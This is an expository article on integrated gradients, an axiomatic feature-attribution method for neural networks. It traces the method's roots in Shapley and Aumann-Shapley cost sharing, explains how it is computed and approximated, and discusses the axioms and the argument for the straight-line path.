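# Integrated gradients and the axiomatic approach to feature attribution

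## Crediting a prediction to its input features

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the parts of that input. Integrated gradients (IG) is a widely used method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and defended it with axioms largely from the economics of cost sharing, the study of how people who share a facility should split the bill.

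Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ features, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and returns one number, the score. A feature might be a pixel, a column of a table, or a word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model). An attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature's share of the score. A positive number means that the feature raised the score, and a negative number means that the feature lowered it. An image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand scores, so the user has to pick one, and the attribution for "cat" will differ from the attribution for "dog" on the same photograph. An attribution also applies to only one input, so a pixel with a large share in one photograph may have none in another. For images, people usually display the attribution as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels with large numbers stand out.

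Sundararajan and colleagues add a second input to the definition, the baseline, which represents missing information. They reason that blaming a cause always involves comparing the situation with one where the cause is absent. For an object recogniser, they use an all-black image as the baseline.

### What people want from attributions

Developers use attributions to find bugs. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. The team also examined a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. Most of the attributions were sensible ("how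 many" pointed to a number), but the word "charles", a spurious feature that the network should have ignored, pushed the prediction towards a yes-or-no answer.

Other uses involve people who never see the code. When a network grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, attributions might show a specialist which parts of a retinal photograph influenced the grade, and the specialist could consider them in a borderline case. A customer may want reasons for an insurance premium that a model set from credit records. The size of each feature's contribution matters there as well as its rank, since the contributions should add up to the premium.

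A rejected loan applicant wants recourse, which is to know which entry on the form to change and in which direction. Unlike the other requests, this one depends on how the model would score inputs it has not yet been given. An attribution divides up a score that already exists. The impossibility theorems of 2024 depend on this difference.

### Gradients and the linear case

For one kind of model attribution is easy. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

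$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The model $f(x) = 1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$ gives a score of 6 for the input $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 1$. The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature rises slightly while the others stay fixed. Here the rates are the weights, 2 and −3. Multiplying each rate by its feature's value gives 8 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. These add up to 5, the difference between the score of 6 and the model's score of 1 when both features are zero.

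The gradient gives the effect of a small change, and gradient times input gives each feature's share of the score. The shares add up to the whole score because the gradient is constant. Each unit of $x_1$ adds 2 to the score, whatever the starting value of $x_1$ and whatever the value of $x_2$. People who build linear models routinely inspect these products to debug predictions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient times input implicitly uses an input of all zeros as its baseline.

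Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. The score of such a network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer backward calculation also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one pass. For each pixel, the team took the largest absolute value across the colour channels and drew the result as a saliency map. The maps were informative enough for the team to use them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error was 46.4%, with a network trained without any object locations. The winner, which was trained with object locations, had an error of 29.9%.

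### Saturation

The trouble starts when the rates vary. Neural networks contain many rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature and a single ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that point. Its output therefore rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, and $x$ is responsible for the entire rise because it is the only input. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero, and gradient times input gives $x$ a credit of $2 \times 0 = 0$.

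This flattening is called saturation, and it is common when a classifier has more evidence than it needs. Once the score for "fireboat" is close to its maximum, a slight change to any part of the boat barely affects it. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a fireboat for which the gradients concentrate on irrelevant features.

Deleting features one at a time does not solve this problem. Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-feature version in which the output stops increasing once the features sum to 1. If both equal 1, setting either one to zero does not change the output, so a deletion test would give neither feature any credit. They also describe a case where gradient times input gives a feature too much credit. A ReLU that stays at zero until $x$ passes 10 has an output of almost zero just above 10, but its gradient has jumped from 0 to 1. Gradient times input therefore assigns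 slightly more than 10 to $x$ and offsets it by assigning −10 to the constant term.

By 2017 several groups had tried to do better by changing what travels backwards through the network.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. It runs the usual backward pass but also discards every negative signal that arrives at a ReLU. The resulting pictures are cleaner than those from plain gradients, but they no longer show a true gradient of the model.

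Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions.

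DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) runs the network on both the real input and a reference input, and records how much each neuron's activity differs between them. It then passes those differences back by fixed rules, so that the features' contributions add up to the difference in output. In the one-feature example, with a reference of $x = 0$, the feature gets the full credit of 1.

Guided backpropagation does not solve saturation, because a ReLU that is off at the input still blocks the signal. It can also miss features that count against the prediction. The two 2017 papers describe LRP differently. Shrikumar and colleagues report that its original rules, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, which would mean that LRP also fails under saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues group it with DeepLIFT, as a method that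 gets past flat regions by taking one large step from a baseline. They object that both methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function but are implemented differently.

### Sharing a payoff: the Shapley value and SHAP

A separate line of work began with the problem of how people should split what they earn together. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and the two together earn 50. If Ann starts and Ben joins, she adds 10 and he adds 40. If Ben starts and Ann joins, he adds 20 and she adds 30. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, averages each person's contribution over the possible orders of arrival, so Ann gets 20 and Ben gets 30. Each gets what they would earn alone plus half of the extra 20 they earn together.

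For $n$ players, with $v(S)$ standing for what a group $S$ can earn, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$ when the players join in random order. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

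Lundberg and Lee turned this into a family of attribution methods called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which builds on their earlier *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). The features are the players, and the value of a group of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. This value starts at the average prediction, when no features are known, and reaches the actual prediction once all of them have been revealed. SHAP credits each feature with the change in value when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, feature $i$ receives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average. This is gradient times input, with the input measured from its average instead of from zero.

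Lundberg and Lee also showed that six earlier methods, including LRP and DeepLIFT, produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one term per feature. Only Shapley values satisfy three properties within that form: the constant and the terms add up to the output; a missing feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its term does not fall. This result applies only after someone has decided what a missing feature means. One option is to average over plausible values given the known features, and another is to draw the missing values independently of them. The two generally give different Shapley values when features are correlated.

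The other difficulty is computation, because the number of groups doubles with every added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000. SHAP methods therefore mostly estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

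### Sharing a cost

Economists had meanwhile applied the same mathematics to cost-sharing problems, in which several users place demands on a common service, the total cost depends on all the demands together, and the charges must cover that cost exactly. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, an early application, Billera, Heath and Raanan looked for fair rates for a service that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for. The organisation was Cornell University, according to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), who proposed the same approach for the cost of transporting cargo.

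Suppose the first ten telephone lines cost 100 dollars each and every further line costs 50. A small department needs 10 lines and a large one needs 30, so their combined bill is 2,500 dollars. Charging both departments the marginal cost of 50 for every line would recover only 2,000. Gradient times input makes the same mistake on a curved function, because it applies the final rate to the whole distance.

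If the departments are the players, the Shapley value divides the full cost between them. The small department pays 1,000 if it comes first and 500 if it comes second, so its average share is 750, and the large one pays the remaining 1,750. The Aumann-Shapley method, named after Shapley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, treats each line as a player (*On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, 2005). All the lines are alike, so each costs 62.50, and the small department pays 625. When demands are continuous quantities, the equivalent method increases them all from zero in fixed proportion and charges each user for the growth in its own demand at the marginal cost at each point.

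Both splits are exact, and neither is obviously fairer. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, supported the Aumann-Shapley method by proving that it is the only procedure with four desirable properties. Those properties concern only costs and quantities, so an accountant can judge them without knowing any game theory.

Integrated gradients is the Aumann-Shapley method with a neural network as the cost function, feature values as the demands, and a baseline in place of the starting point of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), an earlier paper that Sundararajan co-wrote, also treats attribution as a cost-sharing problem. It shows that only one method satisfies a set of axioms for functions that are linear in each variable separately, plus any sum of one-variable functions. Deep networks generally fall outside that class, where the axioms no longer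 single out one method.

### Why axioms rather than tests

Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing the competing methods on real networks and keeping the one that performed best, but they gave this up. One existing test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score drops, since a good method should find the pixels that matter. But the score may drop only because the altered image looks like nothing the network met in training. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings sometimes influence the prediction too. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a picture of a cabbage butterfly, the method highlighted part of the leaf as well as the insect. A box test would count the leaf as an error whether or not the network was using it.

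When an attribution map looks wrong, the cause may be the altered data, the model, or the attribution method, and the team could not devise a test to distinguish them. A network that relies on the wrong pixels should produce a strange-looking map. A method that always gave tidy maps would hide the bugs developers are looking for.

Sundararajan and colleagues first stated what any acceptable method must do for every network, then proved that a particular method does it. Some of these requirements, or axioms, are hard to dispute. For example, a feature that alone changed the output must receive some credit, a requirement the plain gradient fails. They say this approach rules out artifacts of the method, but they do not address the other two sources of error. The approach also rules out those artifacts only if the axioms are the right ones. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree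 about a prediction, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

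## How integrated gradients are computed

Where gradient times input uses the rate at the input, integrated gradients uses the average rate over the whole distance from the baseline. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method multiplies the integral of the gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, so a feature that equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it.

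The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the input, at $\alpha = 1$. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the photograph with brightness scaled by $\alpha$. The fraction under the integral is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point given by $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of this gradient along the line.

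For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ saturates at $x = 1$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, its gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so $x$ gets a credit of 1, which is the function's entire rise. In a linear model the gradient never changes, so the formula reduces to the weight times the distance from the baseline.

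The model must be able to process the intermediate points sensibly. Scaling down a photograph's pixel values produces a dimmer photograph, but halving the values that describe a molecule produces a description of no real molecule. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a forerunner of the 2017 paper, argued that such points are acceptable because the network treats its inputs as ordinary numbers and the scaled values stay between 0 and 1. Some inputs have no intermediate points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) gives the example of two runs of a bank's loss forecast that cover different loans or use different code, and recommends Shapley values for such changes.

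### Why the attributions add up

Completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the change in output, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the model's score at each point of the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum with one term per feature:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

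Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the score between the baseline and the input. Integrating the right side one term at a time gives the attributions, which must therefore add up to the same amount:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Each attribution is one feature's term in $g'$, added up along the line. Users can add attributions over a pixel's three colour channels, for example, or over the numbers in a word's embedding, and the totals still sum to the whole change.

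The proof needs care with neural networks because a ReLU has a kink where its gradient does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the model is continuous and that its kinks take up no volume in the space of inputs. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0 instead of 1. The assumption also allows $\max(x_1, x_2)$, whose kinks lie only on the line $x_1 = x_2$, which has no area. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs entirely along that line, where neither partial derivative exists.

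Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof with two conditions. The model must be Lipschitz continuous, which means its steepness has a fixed limit, and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition. The second fails only if the line from baseline to input runs along a kink. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines the method only for paths on which the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere.

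### A worked example

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 3 along the line of points $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$.

The gradient for $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which is $3\alpha$ on the line. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 1 gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1.5. The gradient for $x_2$ is $\alpha$, with an average of 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1.5 again. The sum is 3, as completeness requires. Gradient times input would give each feature 3, for a total of 6.

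Lerma and Lucas picture this kind of split by drawing the path in a plane, with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical. The area under the path is the attribution of $x_1$, and the area above it, up to the top of the rectangle, is the attribution of $x_2$. Here the rectangle is 1 wide and 3 high, and the straight line cuts it in half. A curved path between the same corners could cut it unevenly, but the two areas would still add up to 3.

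A deep network rarely allows anyone to solve the integral by hand, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a Riemann sum, which averages the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 4$ in the product example, the gradients for $x_1$ are 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Their average is 1.875, so $x_1$ gets that instead of the exact 1.5, and so does $x_2$ by the same calculation. In general, each feature gets $1.5(1 + 1/m)$. With 20 steps, this is 1.575, an error of 5%.

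The sum is too high because the gradient grows along the line and the formula samples it at the end of each step. Sampling in the middle of each step would remove the error here, even with a single step. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the gradients are 1.5 and 0.5, which give exactly 1.5 for each feature. This works because these gradients grow linearly, which a real network's do not. Captum, a software library for attribution, offers several sampling rules. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page, the default is 50 points placed by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which uses uneven positions and weights so that the result is exact for polynomials up to a high degree.

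### Checking the approximation

Users can use completeness to check whether they have taken enough steps. They run the network on the input and on the baseline, then compare the difference between the two scores with the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought these two values within 5% of each other, and they advised developers to check the gap and add steps if it was larger. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear. Each step requires one gradient calculation, which covers all the features at once.

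The forerunner paper gives a small example of the check. Given "the shareholders claimed more", a language model assigned the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. The attributions for the four words, in order, were −0.1814, −0.1363, 0.1890 and 0.6609, which add up to 0.5322. Most of the credit goes to "more", as a reader of English would expect, although the plain gradient for that word was slightly negative.

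Later measurements suggest that the low end of the recommended range is risky for image networks. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured the gap on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier Inception-v3. With a black baseline, the gradients change fastest at about $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. With 16 evenly spaced steps, only a couple of points fall near there. They used 200 photographs to find where the gradients change fastest, then moved the sampling points closer to there.

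| Steps | Average gap, even spacing | Average gap, adjusted spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Adjusted spacing helps most when steps are scarce. Even 128 steps missed the 5% target on average.

Other networks behave differently. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the change in output among routes through a network, reports a gap below 1% on 1,012 images of the digit 3 with the fewest steps it tried. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps in its comparisons of image methods. No single number of steps is safe for every network,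 so it is worth checking the gap each time.

Passing this check does not guarantee that the individual attributions are right. A theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) states that the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the total change, where too much credit for one feature can offset too little for another. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Four steps of the Riemann sum give 1.25 and −1.25. These add up to the correct total of zero, but each is off by 25%. Swain and Singhi point out that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error. Although a large gap proves that there are too few steps, a small one is weaker evidence that there are enough.

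The integral can be computed exactly for networks built entirely from piecewise linear parts such as ReLUs. The gradient along the line is constant between kinks, so a program can find every kink and add up the pieces between them. According to Swain and Singhi, this takes about 14,000 gradient calculations per image for large models. It also doesn't work for the many modern networks with parts that are not piecewise linear.

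### Where on the line the credit arises

In image networks, the score tends to rise at small values of $\alpha$ and then flatten. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article in the journal Distill, plots this pattern for the correct class in Inception V4, another ImageNet classifier, as a photograph brightens from the baseline. A second curve shows that the running total of the attributions, computed with 500 points, follows the change in the score. The large gradients are concentrated near the start of the line.

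Sundararajan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2016 with GoogLeNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. For most of 30 randomly chosen photographs, the score had flattened by $\alpha = 0.2$. In a picture of a reflex camera, the gradients of the dark copies were largest on the camera itself, while those of the full-brightness picture were largest above and to the left of it. When the team blacked out parts of those surrounding areas, the camera score rose from 0.994 to 0.997, so the plain gradient had highlighted pixels that the prediction did not need.

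The early part of the line accounts for most of the sum of the attributions, but the later part can contribute more to the attributions of individual pixels. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the line at the point where the score had completed 90% of its rise. On Inception-v3 this happened at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. The pixel attributions from the rest of the line were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the early part, but they made up only 10% of the sum because positive and negative values nearly cancelled out. The ratio was about 1.8 for two other image networks.

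The attributions from the late part of the line also looked noisier. When Miglani and colleagues left that part out, the resulting ranking of pixels did better than the full method's in a deletion test on all three networks (0.284 against 0.249 on Inception-v3, where higher is better). Deletion tests are imperfect evidence, but even without them, the size of the late attributions shows that much of a saliency map's appearance can come from a part of the line where the score hardly changed. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the score and the gradients along the line before relying on the map.

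Their results are for the network's raw class scores. Most classifiers then apply a softmax to turn these scores into probabilities. If the class has probability $p$, the softmax multiplies the gradient of its raw score by $p(1 - p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. Attributing the probability instead of the raw score can therefore reduce the contribution from the late part of the line when the network is confident.

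### The applications in the 2017 paper

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated the method on five networks. They showed selected examples, without controlled comparisons, and left readers to judge whether the attributions made sense. For GoogLeNet, they placed maps from integrated gradients next to maps from gradient times input, and judged that the integrated gradients maps better reflected the distinctive features of each image.

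The forerunner paper included two small tests against plain gradients. On 150 images, blacking out the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the score more than blacking out those ranked highest by plain gradients. On 100 images with a hand-drawn box around the object, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside the box in 82 cases, with an average advantage of 8.4 percentage points. The team did not test other methods such as DeepLIFT, and they acknowledged relying heavily on "eyeballing" the maps, which they called subjective and prone to cherry-picking.

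The retinopathy example uses a single retinal photograph. The attributions fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge. The team inferred from this that the network focuses on the boundary. A later reading study examined whether such maps help doctors grade images.

The team applied integrated gradients to the question classifier to extract rules that a programmer could reuse. The attributions identified "total number" as a sign that a question has a numeric answer. They also revealed a spurious trigger, "charles", in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish. For the translation system, the team attributed each piece of the German output to the pieces of the English input. The German "und" was attributed mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

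The chemistry case is the most convincing of the five because the team could check the attributions against the network's design. Five carbon atoms received identical attributions of 0.0043 each, although one had an oxygen neighbour and another did not. The team traced this to the network's single convolution layer, the kind of layer that combines an atom's features with those of its surroundings. Networks with two or more convolution layers did not have the problem. The faulty network's predictions were still accurate, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the fault.

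## The axioms and whether they single out one method

Integrated gradients satisfies every axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Several other methods do too, so the team also argued that the straight line is the right path. Mathematicians pointed out gaps in that argument in 2021 and 2022, and later closed most of them by adding further axioms.

### What each axiom requires

Sensitivity (a) applies when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature. If the model's output also differs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution, because nothing else could have caused the change. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both violate this axiom because of saturation.

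Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, so an attribution of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 units of that change. Gradient times input violates this axiom on the product $x_1x_2$.

For integrated gradients, completeness implies sensitivity (a), because a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution. If only one feature differs from its baseline, that feature therefore gets the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues presented the implication as general, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it depends on unchanged features getting zero. Without that condition, a method could satisfy completeness and still credit the wrong feature.

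Sensitivity (b), which economists call the dummy axiom, requires that any feature the model ignores get zero attribution. In cost sharing, this means that nobody pays for a cost they did not cause. Other principles are also defensible there, since postal services often charge the same for rural and urban letters although rural delivery costs more. The case for the axiom is stronger with attributions, because someone who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's sex needs a method that gives sex zero attribution when the model ignores it. One common version of SHAP breaks this axiom, as described below.

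Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, such as an ensemble that averages the predictions of several networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for those models. Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 saliency maps break this axiom because they show the absolute values of gradients. If two models have gradients of 1 and −1 at a pixel, each model's map shows a 1 there, but the map for their sum shows a 0 instead of the 2 that linearity requires.

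Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, even if their layers are arranged differently. Training can produce many different sets of weights that give the same output for every input, and the attributions should not depend on which set it produces. Gradients satisfy this axiom because, by the chain rule, multiplying the rates of change through the intermediate layers gives the same result as calculating directly how fast the output changes with a feature.

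DeepLIFT and LRP break this axiom because they replace these instantaneous rates with ratios of differences between the input and a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. When $x_1$ is smaller, neither expression is positive and both networks return 0. The networks therefore compute the same function, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ for both networks.

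DeepLIFT divides the change in a ReLU's output by the change in its input, then multiplies the change in each term that feeds the ReLU by that ratio. In $f$, the inner expression rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half. The contributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In $g$, the inner expression rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises by only 2, so $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes −1.

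Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because the chain rule fails for ratios of differences. The rule does hold for the formula they print, which has a single quantity at each stage, because the intermediate differences cancel. It fails when several signals meet in one unit, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do here.

Two features are symmetric if swapping them never changes the output, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a model that depends only on their sum. Symmetry preservation requires such features to get equal attributions when they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values one layer at a time, breaks this axiom. Its example is the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature equal to 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input. The features get ¼, ¼ and ½ if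 the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first. Symmetry requires ⅓ each. Deep SHAP also breaks implementation invariance, because its attributions depend on the order of multiplication.

### Path methods

Nothing in the completeness proof depends on the line being straight. A path method adds up gradients along any chosen path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$:

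$$A^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

The factor $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes along the path. On the straight line, it is the constant $x_i - x'_i$, which gives the formula for integrated gradients.

Every path method satisfies four of the axioms. It is implementation invariant because it uses only the function's gradients. It satisfies linearity because the gradient of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their gradients. It satisfies sensitivity (b) because a feature that doesn't affect the model's output has a gradient of zero everywhere. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, as it does for the straight-line path.

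Methods that satisfy these four axioms can still give different attributions. For the function $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the straight-line path gives each feature 1.5. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$ to 3 gives $x_1$ nothing, because the output stays at zero while $x_1$ changes, and gives $x_2$ all 3. Raising $x_2$ first gives all 3 to $x_1$ instead.

Averages of path methods also satisfy the four axioms. Averaging the attributions from the two one-at-a-time paths gives each feature 1.5, which is its Shapley value when the features are the players and a feature that has not yet joined keeps its baseline value. With $n$ features, the average is over $n!$ paths, one for each order in which the features can join.

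Most of the theory concerns monotone paths, on which each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value without reversing direction. The one-at-a-time paths and the straight line are all monotone.

### Friedman's theorem

The claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms comes from research on cost sharing. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved a theorem about dividing a total cost among users when that cost depends on their demands. The cost is zero when nobody demands anything, never falls when a demand rises, and has a continuous gradient everywhere. No user's share may be negative. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. Friedman needed only part of linearity, that the shares for the sum of two cost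 functions are the sums of the shares for each.

Sundararajan and colleagues carried this over to neural networks, stating that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduced Blur IG, a method that follows a path of progressively less blurred images. The paper cites the same theorem for a different list of axioms, with affine scale invariance in place of implementation invariance. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when an input's units or zero point change. For example, a model that takes temperature in Celsius should get the same attributions as the same model rewritten for Fahrenheit.

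Friedman's theorem uses neither implementation invariance nor affine scale invariance. Implementation invariance is automatic in economics, where a method uses only the cost function. Affine scale invariance is an additional restriction, and Friedman shows in a working paper that the methods that satisfy it come from paths unaffected by scale. Both versions also leave out averages of path methods, although the Shapley value is one of these averages.

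### The argument for the straight line

Even if the axioms lead to path methods, someone still has to choose a path. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing the straight one. It is the simplest, and they claimed as a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The function $x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), illustrates the idea of the proof. The two features are interchangeable, so they should get 0.5 each. Suppose the path follows the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, on which $x_2$ lags behind $x_1$. The attribution of $x_1$ is then $\int_0^1 x_1^2\,dx_1 = 1/3$, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 2/3. $x_2$ gets more because $x_1$ is already large when most of the increase in $x_2$ happens.

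A path could let one feature lead for a while and then the other, so that the errors cancel over the whole journey. The proof therefore picks out a single stretch. The two features are level at some value $a$ when it begins and level again at $b$ when it ends, and one of them lags throughout. Then it builds a symmetric function that varies only on that stretch:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_ix_j - a^2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_ix_j - b^2) + a^2$$

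This function equals the product $x_ix_j$ while the product lies between $a^2$ and $b^2$, and is constant otherwise. Only the chosen stretch of the path contributes to the attributions, and the lagging feature gets the larger share. Any path on which the two features ever take different values therefore fails the symmetry test for some function. The formula comes from *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025). Lerma and Lucas noticed that the function in the original proof is given two conflicting values where one feature is below $a$ and the other is above $b$.

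### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The 2017 theorem compares integrated gradients only with other single-path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the Shapley value also satisfies all their axioms, including symmetry, but gives different attributions.

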